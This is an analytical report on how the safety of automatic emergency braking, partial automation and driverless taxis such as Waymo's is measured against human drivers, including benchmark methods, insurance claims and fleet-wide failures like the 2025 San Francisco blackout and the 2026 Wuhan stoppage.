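The newest report, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), identifies conditions in which equipped cars make up an unusually large share of relevant crashes. These conditions were wintry road surfaces, curves and older drivers for emergency braking, and collisions with people aged 15 to 19 for pedestrian braking. The report gives no new estimate of effectiveness. A large share may mean that a system works poorly in those conditions, or that equipped cars meet them more often.

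### Testing the assumption with real mileage

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) compares quasi-induced exposure with crashes per mile, using odometer readings that the nine carmakers provided for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups. Emergency braking reduced relevant crashes by 50% (interval 47% to 53%) when measured by crashes per mile, and by 48% (44% to 51%) when measured by quasi-induced exposure on the same vehicles.

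Emergency braking may affect the control crashes. In the mileage data, other vehicles ran into the back of equipped cars 6% less often per mile (1% to 10%), although a second analysis that treated each vehicle separately was consistent with no difference. If the 6% is right, the control count for equipped cars is slightly too low and the method understates the benefit. Correcting for this raises the estimate from 48% to 51% (1 − 0.52 × 0.94).

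This suggests that emergency braking doesn't often stop cars for no reason, which is the most obvious new failure it could add. If it did, other drivers should hit equipped cars from behind more often, not less. But PARTS pools its data, so one model with a badly tuned brake could go unnoticed in the average.

The check is less useful for detecting bias from careful drivers. PARTS did not know who had driven the miles, so the mileage calculation could not adjust for age or sex. Quasi-induced exposure could have done so, but PARTS left those factors out to keep the two calculations comparable. Both results would therefore be too high if safer drivers owned the equipped cars. The two methods also do not agree for every kind of automation. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, estimated that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than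 human drivers did, while others ran into them 40% less often. Quasi-induced exposure would have given 85% instead of 91%.

The mileage figures also show how big a randomized trial would have to be. Cars without emergency braking had one relevant crash per 4.5 million miles, so about 38,000 of them, each driven 12,000 miles a year, would have 100 such crashes in a year. A one-year trial with that many cars in each group could easily detect a 50% reduction in these crashes, but not a 9% reduction in pedestrian crashes, which are much rarer.

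### Partial automation

Partial automation ought to add to these gains, since it keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead before an emergency develops. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), an IIHS study, tested this with Nissan Rogue SUVs from model years 2017–2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013–2017. It used police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, with mileage estimated from odometer readings. It counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on highways without intersections, where drivers mostly use such systems, and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

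Nissan Rogues with emergency braking alone had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without it, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Drivers seldom use partial automation on these roads, and below 37 miles per hour the Rogue's lane centering works only behind another vehicle. If partial automation was preventing the additional crashes, the difference between the two groups should have mostly disappeared.

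| Rogues with partial automation, compared with those that had only the matching crash-avoidance system | Highways | Roads at 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer (0 to 45) | 43% fewer (20 to 59) |
| Lane-departure crashes | 25% fewer (0 to 44) | 31% fewer (7 to 49) |

The difference persisted on the slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of it. On highways in the dark, Rogues with partial automation had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane-departure systems alone. Headlights may be one reason, since IIHS (2024) noted that the partially automated cars were more likely to have the better of Nissan's headlights. But good headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%. They are also unlikely to explain the difference in rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the taillights ahead.

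BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only lane warning and lane keeping, but the confidence interval runs from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino did not compare the BMWs' rear-end crashes because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system that combined radar with a camera. Insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models also showed no significant extra benefit from partial automation. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

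That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The Rogue analysis included only 69 highway lane-departure crashes in cars with partial automation, and its mileage figures did not separate highways from other roads. The cars are now 7 to 13 years old and had early versions of the technology. The newer evidence, from PARTS, is indirect. It covers cars up to model year 2023, and those with lane centering did about as well as those with lane keeping alone (4% and 5% for all crashes, 11% and 9% for moderate or worse injuries). PARTS did not limit this comparison to highways or to cars with full partial automation, but it shows no sign of a large improvement from newer systems.

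### Why the extra benefit is hard to find

Partial automation may add little safety largely because emergency braking already prevents about half of the rear-end crashes that partial automation might prevent. Rear-end and lane-departure crashes on interstate highways made up only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021, according to Cicchino. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, a perfect system could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes.

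Many drivers use it much less. In one trial of Volvo's system, drivers had it on for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. If a system halved the crash rate while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of highway miles, equipped cars would have only 10% fewer highway crashes. The BMW study could not have distinguished that reduction from zero. For the same reason, it could not have detected a system that made driving moderately more dangerous while it was on.

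Inattention could cancel some of the benefit. Cicchino reviews several studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more often and for longer. They may trust the system too much, a problem known as automation complacency. Safeguards could help, but IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) found that many cars did not adequately monitor whether the driver was watching the road.

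Risk compensation is a different mechanism, in which people who feel safer choose to take more risk. A driver who trusts automatic emergency braking might follow the car ahead more closely. If the system prevents half the crashes that dangerous moments would otherwise cause, but drivers get into 20% more such moments, crashes fall by 40% instead of 50% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). Dangerous moments would have to double to cancel the whole benefit.

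The 49% figure for emergency braking already includes any such compensation, because PARTS counted crashes on real roads with real drivers. It would miss compensation that leads to other kinds of crashes, such as when a driver goes faster and runs off a bend. The evidence on how drivers behave with partial automation is mixed. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* describes an IIHS survey in which regular users said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on. But studies of adaptive cruise control, one of the two components of partial automation, have found longer following distances and less tailgating. Neither result shows how the number of crashes changed.

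Overlap and low use are enough to explain why the studies found no clear benefit, and the crash data cannot show whether inattention or risk compensation also contributed. Records of when the system was on would help, and PARTS wants to collect them, but researchers would still need a fair comparison. Drivers use partial automation less on sharp curves, where cars are more likely to run off the road, so miles with the system on would look safer even if it did nothing. A carmaker could avoid this problem by showing a randomly chosen half of its owners a reminder to use the system on highways, then comparing all highway crashes in the two groups.

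## Comparing machines with human operators: driverless cars

Analysts can judge emergency braking by comparing cars that have it with similar cars that don't. Driverless taxis can't be compared this way, because nobody drives the same cars by hand on the same trips. The benchmark has to come from people driving other cars, and most of the disagreement about driverless safety is about how to calculate that benchmark. Waymo publishes a detailed benchmark and, unlike its American competitors, its driverless mileage, so nearly everything known about driverless crash rates is about Waymo.

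### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and state mileage estimates for the counties where it runs taxis. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeway crashes and miles.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a Waymo car collides with a private car, only one of the two vehicles belongs to Waymo's fleet, so Waymo's rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo's relative risk look about 75% higher than it is.

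The next step adjusts the human benchmark for where in a city the taxis drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does three fifths of its driving downtown, its benchmark should be 4.4, the rate human drivers would have if they did the same share of their driving there. Waymo makes this adjustment with crash and mileage figures for small areas of each city.

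Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that the police never hear about. NHTSA puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so the police record covers 68% of the true number. In the figures through June 2026, the benchmark works out at about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles before the correction and 3.77 after it:

$$\frac{2.56}{1 - 0.32} \approx 3.77$$

For its own cars, Waymo counts every collision reported to NHTSA in which anyone claimed an injury, whoever was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was properly parked, because police records would not count the car in those cases either.

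By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance, so the reduction is 841 crashes, or 82%. Without the reporting correction, the expected number for human drivers falls to about 695 and the reduction to 74%.

The correction is weak because it uses a national estimate, though reporting habits may differ between cities, and because Waymo says it cannot easily attach a confidence interval to the correction. But the uncorrected figure of 74% is probably too low, because it compares all injuries alleged after Waymo crashes with only the human crashes reported to police. Airbag deployments are a useful check because Waymo applies no correction to that data. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent,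 at 0.29 per million miles against 1.61. Crashes with a serious or fatal injury were 95% less frequent, but that figure is based on about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%.

In a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, company researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The group's earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. The reduction has stayed at around 80% since then, while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

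These totals pool every version of the software, which could hide a rise or fall in the crash rate. Waymo's website gives an older count of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The total is now about 80, so the rate over the following 200 million miles was about 0.23 per million. Newer software may explain the drop, although the taxis also moved into new areas during that time.

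### Which crashes fall most

The table sets Waymo's injury crashes through June 2026 against the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
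| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Crashes at intersections account for nearly half of the 841 crashes avoided. Front-to-rear crashes fall least and make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

This last group mixes crashes in which Waymo hits the car ahead with crashes in which somebody hits Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues separated them in their IIHS study. They counted two-vehicle crashes that a person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars hit the car ahead in 2 of these crashes and were hit from behind in 13. The reductions of 91% and 40% are based on these counts. The 40% is uncertain, with a range from 65% fewer to 3% more, so other drivers may be hitting Waymo cars from behind about as often as they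 hit anyone else. That would not be surprising, since even careful driving gives a car little control over the driver behind it.

### The IIHS count

Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting problem by removing minor crashes from the driverless record rather than adding unreported crashes to the human one.

The study began with 1,692 reports filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The study then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, were not really crashes, or occurred while a person was driving, and two more with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

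The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous company name. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, which together make up the 22%.

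They rightly did not treat every towed car as a serious crash, since companies tow an automated car that can no longer drive itself, even if the damage is slight. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of the same federal files through August 2026, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which only the other vehicle was.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in the sample, of which 25 were a clear yes and 39 a maybe:

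| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Teoh and colleagues used the middle row out of caution. The bottom row is even worse for Waymo than the 45% implied by the industry-wide share, because only 17% of Waymo's driverless crashes passed the test, compared with 22% for all companies.

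Some evidence suggests that the researchers' judgments were sensible. NHTSA's files mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers marked "yes", 42% of those they marked "maybe" and 16% of the rest. That is about 180 crashes in total, close to the 159 they kept, although police may attend a minor crash just because a driverless car is involved.

A harder problem is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read them to determine which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle hit the other, but the model identified only 7 of these from the text. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS researchers also relied on the companies' wording to decide which vehicle hit the other.

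### Why the two results differ

Most of the difference between 68% and 82% comes from counting different crashes. Waymo's 82% covers only injury crashes, while the IIHS's 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown injury outcome, and including such crashes for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the reduction to 75%.

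The results for individual cities agree less well.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo crashes behind the IIHS figure | IIHS: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower | 31 | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower | 25 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower | 6 | 77% lower |
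| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher | 2 | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result is too uncertain to show whether Waymo crashed more or less often than human drivers, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. One fewer crash would have put its rate 48% below the human rate. Its true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high.

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, or about 4.56 before the reporting correction, while the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's taxis drove mainly in the city during the IIHS study, but its human benchmark covers the whole urban area, including places across the bay such as Oakland. Teoh and colleagues consider this reasonable because people drive throughout the area, and say that a county-level figure would have required more assumptions. Waymo's narrower benchmark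 seems the better match for a taxi trip in central San Francisco, but it depends on estimates of how much people drive in each small district.

The IIHS figure for San Francisco may also be missing many minor human crashes. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco data but only 29% in Phoenix. Part of this difference arises because Arizona required a report for damage above $300, while California required one only above $1,000. Missing minor crashes would make human drivers look safer and help explain why the reduction is 35% for all crashes but 76% for injuries.

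In Waymo's own data, its injury crash rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction reported for a city therefore depends more on the human benchmark than on Waymo's crash rate there. The benchmark differences matter less for the overall IIHS result, since weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

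### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo supplies the mileage for both studies, so if it overstated its miles, its crash rates would be too low. But the IIHS result would disappear only if the cars had driven less than 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million.

Jang compared the mix of crashes without using mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from all companies, the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the figure is 14, with a much wider interval (0 to 45). Jang also found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. These results support the pattern in Waymo's figures, but they don't measure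 how often driverless cars crash.

**The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by drunk drivers.** Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark describes how people actually drive, not how well they could drive. In simulations, Waymo has compared its software with an attentive, sober driver, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

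This matters more because of the hours the taxis work. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, republished a company post about a study that matched human drivers by time of day as well as place. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than expected, and 53% of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. People do about 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when their crash rates are at least twice the average, while Waymo's share of driving at night is about four times as large.

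Whether the benchmark should include drunk drivers depends on how the passenger would otherwise have travelled. Someone leaving a bar at 2 a.m. might have driven home drunk or taken a taxi with a sober driver, and Waymo prevents far more harm in the first case. But drunk driving is unlikely to explain the whole result, because even without the reporting correction, excluding drunk drivers would have to remove about three quarters of human injury crashes to bring the benchmark down to Waymo's rate.

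Professional drivers would be a more demanding comparison, but the evidence on them is old and limited. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) estimated 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo's early driverless service in San Francisco, and between 15.5 and 50.5 for human ride-hailing drivers, depending on the data. Because Waymo's figure is based on only about a million miles, it is indistinguishable from the lowest human estimate. The rates are so high that they must include many minor crashes, which makes them weak evidence about injuries.

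Waymo and IIHS both removed freeways from the human figures, so the comparison is fair for the streets it covers. It doesn't extend to freeways, where Waymo had too few miles for a separate result. The two kinds of road differ for human drivers, whose rate of fatal crashes is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, according to the company research that Awan republished.

**Many of the cars are empty**, so fewer people can be hurt when they crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of these caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. If the empty-car crashes had done so at the same rate as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and the 75% reduction would have been 66%. Jang used data on all driverless operators and estimated that empty cars explain about 42%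 of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars crash less. Having fewer people hurt because some cars are empty is also a benefit, unless the taxis add a lot of traffic. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its safety gain, but this understates the increase needed. At its published crash rates, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaces.

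**Crash figures do not count blocked emergency vehicles.** *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports that a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data. When concerns are raised about stopped cars, Waymo correctly replies that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one, but this does not address the ambulance delay. If a patient died because help came late, none of these records would list the patient as a crash victim. To include such harm, cities would have to log the length of each delay and compare these delays with those that human drivers cause.

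**Other road users may be at risk.** Waymo's injury figures cover everyone hurt in a crash, including people outside its car, and show large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists. The IIHS data are too sparse to confirm the result for cyclists. Waymo had 3 police-reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Neither study can link a stopped taxi to a crash in which a cyclist swerves around it and hits something else, because human crash records and Waymo's own count both omit vehicles that made no contact.

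It is still uncertain whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because its cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Even if Waymo had only two, chance could explain the difference.

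### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a partly separate check, because people seeking compensation have a reason to file a claim even if they never call the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, which other people bring against a vehicle's driver or operator. In the first, covering 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and none for bodily injury.

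The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so better equipment explains only a little of Waymo's advantage.

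These reductions are larger than the 68% in the IIHS study, as expected, because a liability claim usually requires somebody to blame the driver, and in most of Waymo's remaining crashes another vehicle hits the Waymo. The claims are therefore consistent with the crash data on the direction of the effect and on who tends to be at fault. But they aren't fully independent evidence, because Waymo took part in the research and the claim rates are still calculated using its mileage.

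### Other operators

Waymo's results do not apply to driverless cars in general. Chen and Shladover estimated that Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 58.6 and 63.9 crashes per million miles in two phases of its San Francisco service. Both rates were more than four times Waymo's early rate and above the range they estimated for human ride-hailing. The Cruise estimates included minor crashes and came from only about 750,000 miles.

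Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 32 of them in San Francisco, but its crash rate can't be calculated without full mileage data. Its cars would have crashed twice as often as human drivers in San Francisco if they had driven 6.7 million miles there, and half as often if they had driven 27 million. The crash reports may also be incomplete. NHTSA found that Cruise had not fully reported a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise had shut down its driverless service after that crash.

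Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, 10 of which were police-reportable. None of those 10 happened in driverless operation, so they aren't evidence of how its cars perform on their own.

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for a different product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs a person ready to take over. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives one major collision per 5.1 million miles with the system on, compared with one per 0.7 million for American drivers. It notes that such company comparisons use average driving instead of matched cars or drivers. Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the system and its supervisor together, so it could not show how often the car would crash with nobody at the wheel.

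Baidu runs its taxis mainly in China, where NHTSA's reporting order does not apply. The stoppage in Wuhan showed one way its fleet can fail, but comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers would require its collision count, its driverless mileage and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets.

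## Checking for failures that hit many machines at once

Crash rates are a poor measure of correlated failures. One company's driverless taxis run the same software and rely on the same remote staff and mobile network, so a single fault can stop many of them at once.

### How an average hides a mass failure

Reliability engineers met this problem in nuclear plants, where several backup pumps are useless if one cause disables them all. In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American company General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model, which engineers still use. It splits each unit's failure rate λ into failures that the unit has on its own and failures from a cause that strikes every unit:

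$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{own}} + \lambda_{\text{shared}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lambda_{\text{shared}}}{\lambda}$$

The fraction β is the share of a unit's failures that come from the shared cause.

Suppose 100 delivery robots each break down on 1% of days. If β is 0.1, each robot has a 0.9% chance per day of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1% chance per day that all 100 fail together.

| | Independent failures | β = 0.1 |
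|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Ten or more robots fail on the same day | Once in about 36,000 years | Once in about 1,000 days |
| All 100 fail on the same day | Practically never (1 in 10<sup>200</sup>) | Once in about 1,000 days |

Both fleets have the same average, and their records will often look the same over a short period. A fleet with β = 0.1 has a 69% chance of going a year without a mass failure. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 days (eight years) without a mass failure to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once per 1,000 days.

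Adding robots does not shorten the wait for evidence about fleet-wide failures. Ten thousand robots give a hundred times more evidence about individual breakdowns than a hundred robots do, but each day of operation is still only one day of exposure to a fleet-wide failure. Waymo's 271 million miles are therefore strong evidence about its crash rate but much weaker evidence about fleet-wide failures, because the company has run a large fleet for only a few years.

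The model assumes that a shared cause stops every unit, when it often stops only some, and analysts have to estimate β from the few shared failures on record. They commonly use values between 1% and 10% for similar pieces of hardware. β can be much higher for software, because every copy contains the same mistakes, but the copies fail together only if they all meet the situation that triggers a mistake at the same time.

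### San Francisco, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it before crossing.

In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) wrote that this arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited for them at intersections. The company suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

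Delays can grow quickly when many cars need remote help at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 15 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That is about one operator for every 43 cars, which is enough if the cars need help at different times.

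Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (KQED's figure of more than 1,500 robotaxis is the number of stops.) Some of these stops were probably due to ordinary traffic, and over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo counted 62 cars that its own staff or tow trucks had to retrieve and two that emergency crews moved. The city's records show that emergency crews moved at least four.

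*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the harm. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew heading for a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting more than two and a half hours in total, and spent most of that time on hold. Stalled cars also got in the way of seven public transit vehicles. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that busy staff did not record everything.

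All of this would barely change an annual average. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. If every day had six, the year's total would be 2,190, and the 36 extra reports would raise it by less than 2%.

The cause is partly disputed. Some experts suspected that failing mobile networks had cut the cars off from the remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but Waymo blamed the volume of requests in its filing. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiring more operators would shorten a queue but not help a car that has lost its connection.

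Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. The rule was a sensible precaution for each car, but it had become a weakness of the fleet as the fleet grew. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify its cars that a district has lost power, so that they send fewer requests.

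These changes address dark traffic lights, but the next mass stoppage may have another cause. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic on July 4, 2026.

### Wuhan, March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage began at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). More than 100 of Baidu's roughly 1,000 taxis in the city stopped where they were, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The police knew of no injuries, but CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* mentions at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage. It also mentions a similar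 stoppage of Baidu taxis in late 2024.

The police blamed a system failure. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gave a more specific explanation, which was that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and this triggered a safety rule that made them stop on the spot. A passenger's account in Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* fits this explanation, because the passenger heard a recorded message in the car about a "network issue". But Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). It is also unclear how many cars were driving that evening, whether any of them kept going, and if so, why.

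If the explanation is right, the safety rule worked as intended. Stopping is reasonable for one car that has lost its connection on a quiet street, but a hundred cars stopping on busy ring roads are a hazard. A draft Chinese standard completed in June 2026 would require a car that loses its connection to handle the situation with its onboard systems.

China suspended new robotaxi permits after the stoppage and resumed them by late July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). Baidu's taxis began returning to outer districts of Wuhan in August.

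### Faults that every car carries

A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update. Waymo's recalls show that a whole fleet can have the same fault for weeks while it causes visible problems in only a few cars.

In mid-September 2025, Waymo installed a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo reported 3,067 cars with the fault, 12 traffic citations and no collisions in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the cars had a corrected version by November 17.

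The citations were spread over seven weeks because each car could go wrong only when it met a school bus. The next fault came closer to a simultaneous failure, because several cars met the same roadworks on the same day. On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo changed its operations after the Phoenix events, but this did not prevent the ones in May. It then restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and updated all of them by June 29.

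**Did the school-bus fix work?** In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix did not end the problem, but the period after it was much longer, so incidents may still have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix. If NHTSA's count runs to November 2026, it covers more than 30 school weeks afterwards. At an unchanged weekly rate, over three quarters of the incidents would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders cannot do this calculation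 properly.

Some of the later incidents had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A software fix cannot prevent such a mistake if the car still defers to the worker. In response to the inquiry, Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). That is encouraging, but police do not see every violation.

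### One update can also repair every unit

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car slowed but did not stop for a flooded stretch of road. That same day, the company restricted when and where all 3,791 of its cars could drive if there was a risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction was a stopgap while engineers worked on the software, but nobody can change how that many human drivers behave within a day of one making a mistake.

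Shared software also makes each incident more informative, because other cars running it may repeat the same error, whereas one person's careless driving is weak evidence of how others drive. After a Waymo car passed a school bus in Georgia, NHTSA reasoned in October 2025 that similar incidents had probably already happened, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Broken machines can be repaired quickly only if they can still receive the fix. On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of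 the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

AI is not known to have contributed to the crash. CrowdStrike's product uses machine learning to recognize attacks, but the faulty file contained detection rules, not a trained model. CrowdStrike's own root cause analysis (2024) traced the crash to an ordinary programming error. The new rules used 21 input values, but the software on the computers supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have. The company normally let customers delay new versions of its main program, but it sent this type of file to everyone at once. Even an accurate AI product would have the same weakness if it were distributed this way.

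### Do different programs make different mistakes?

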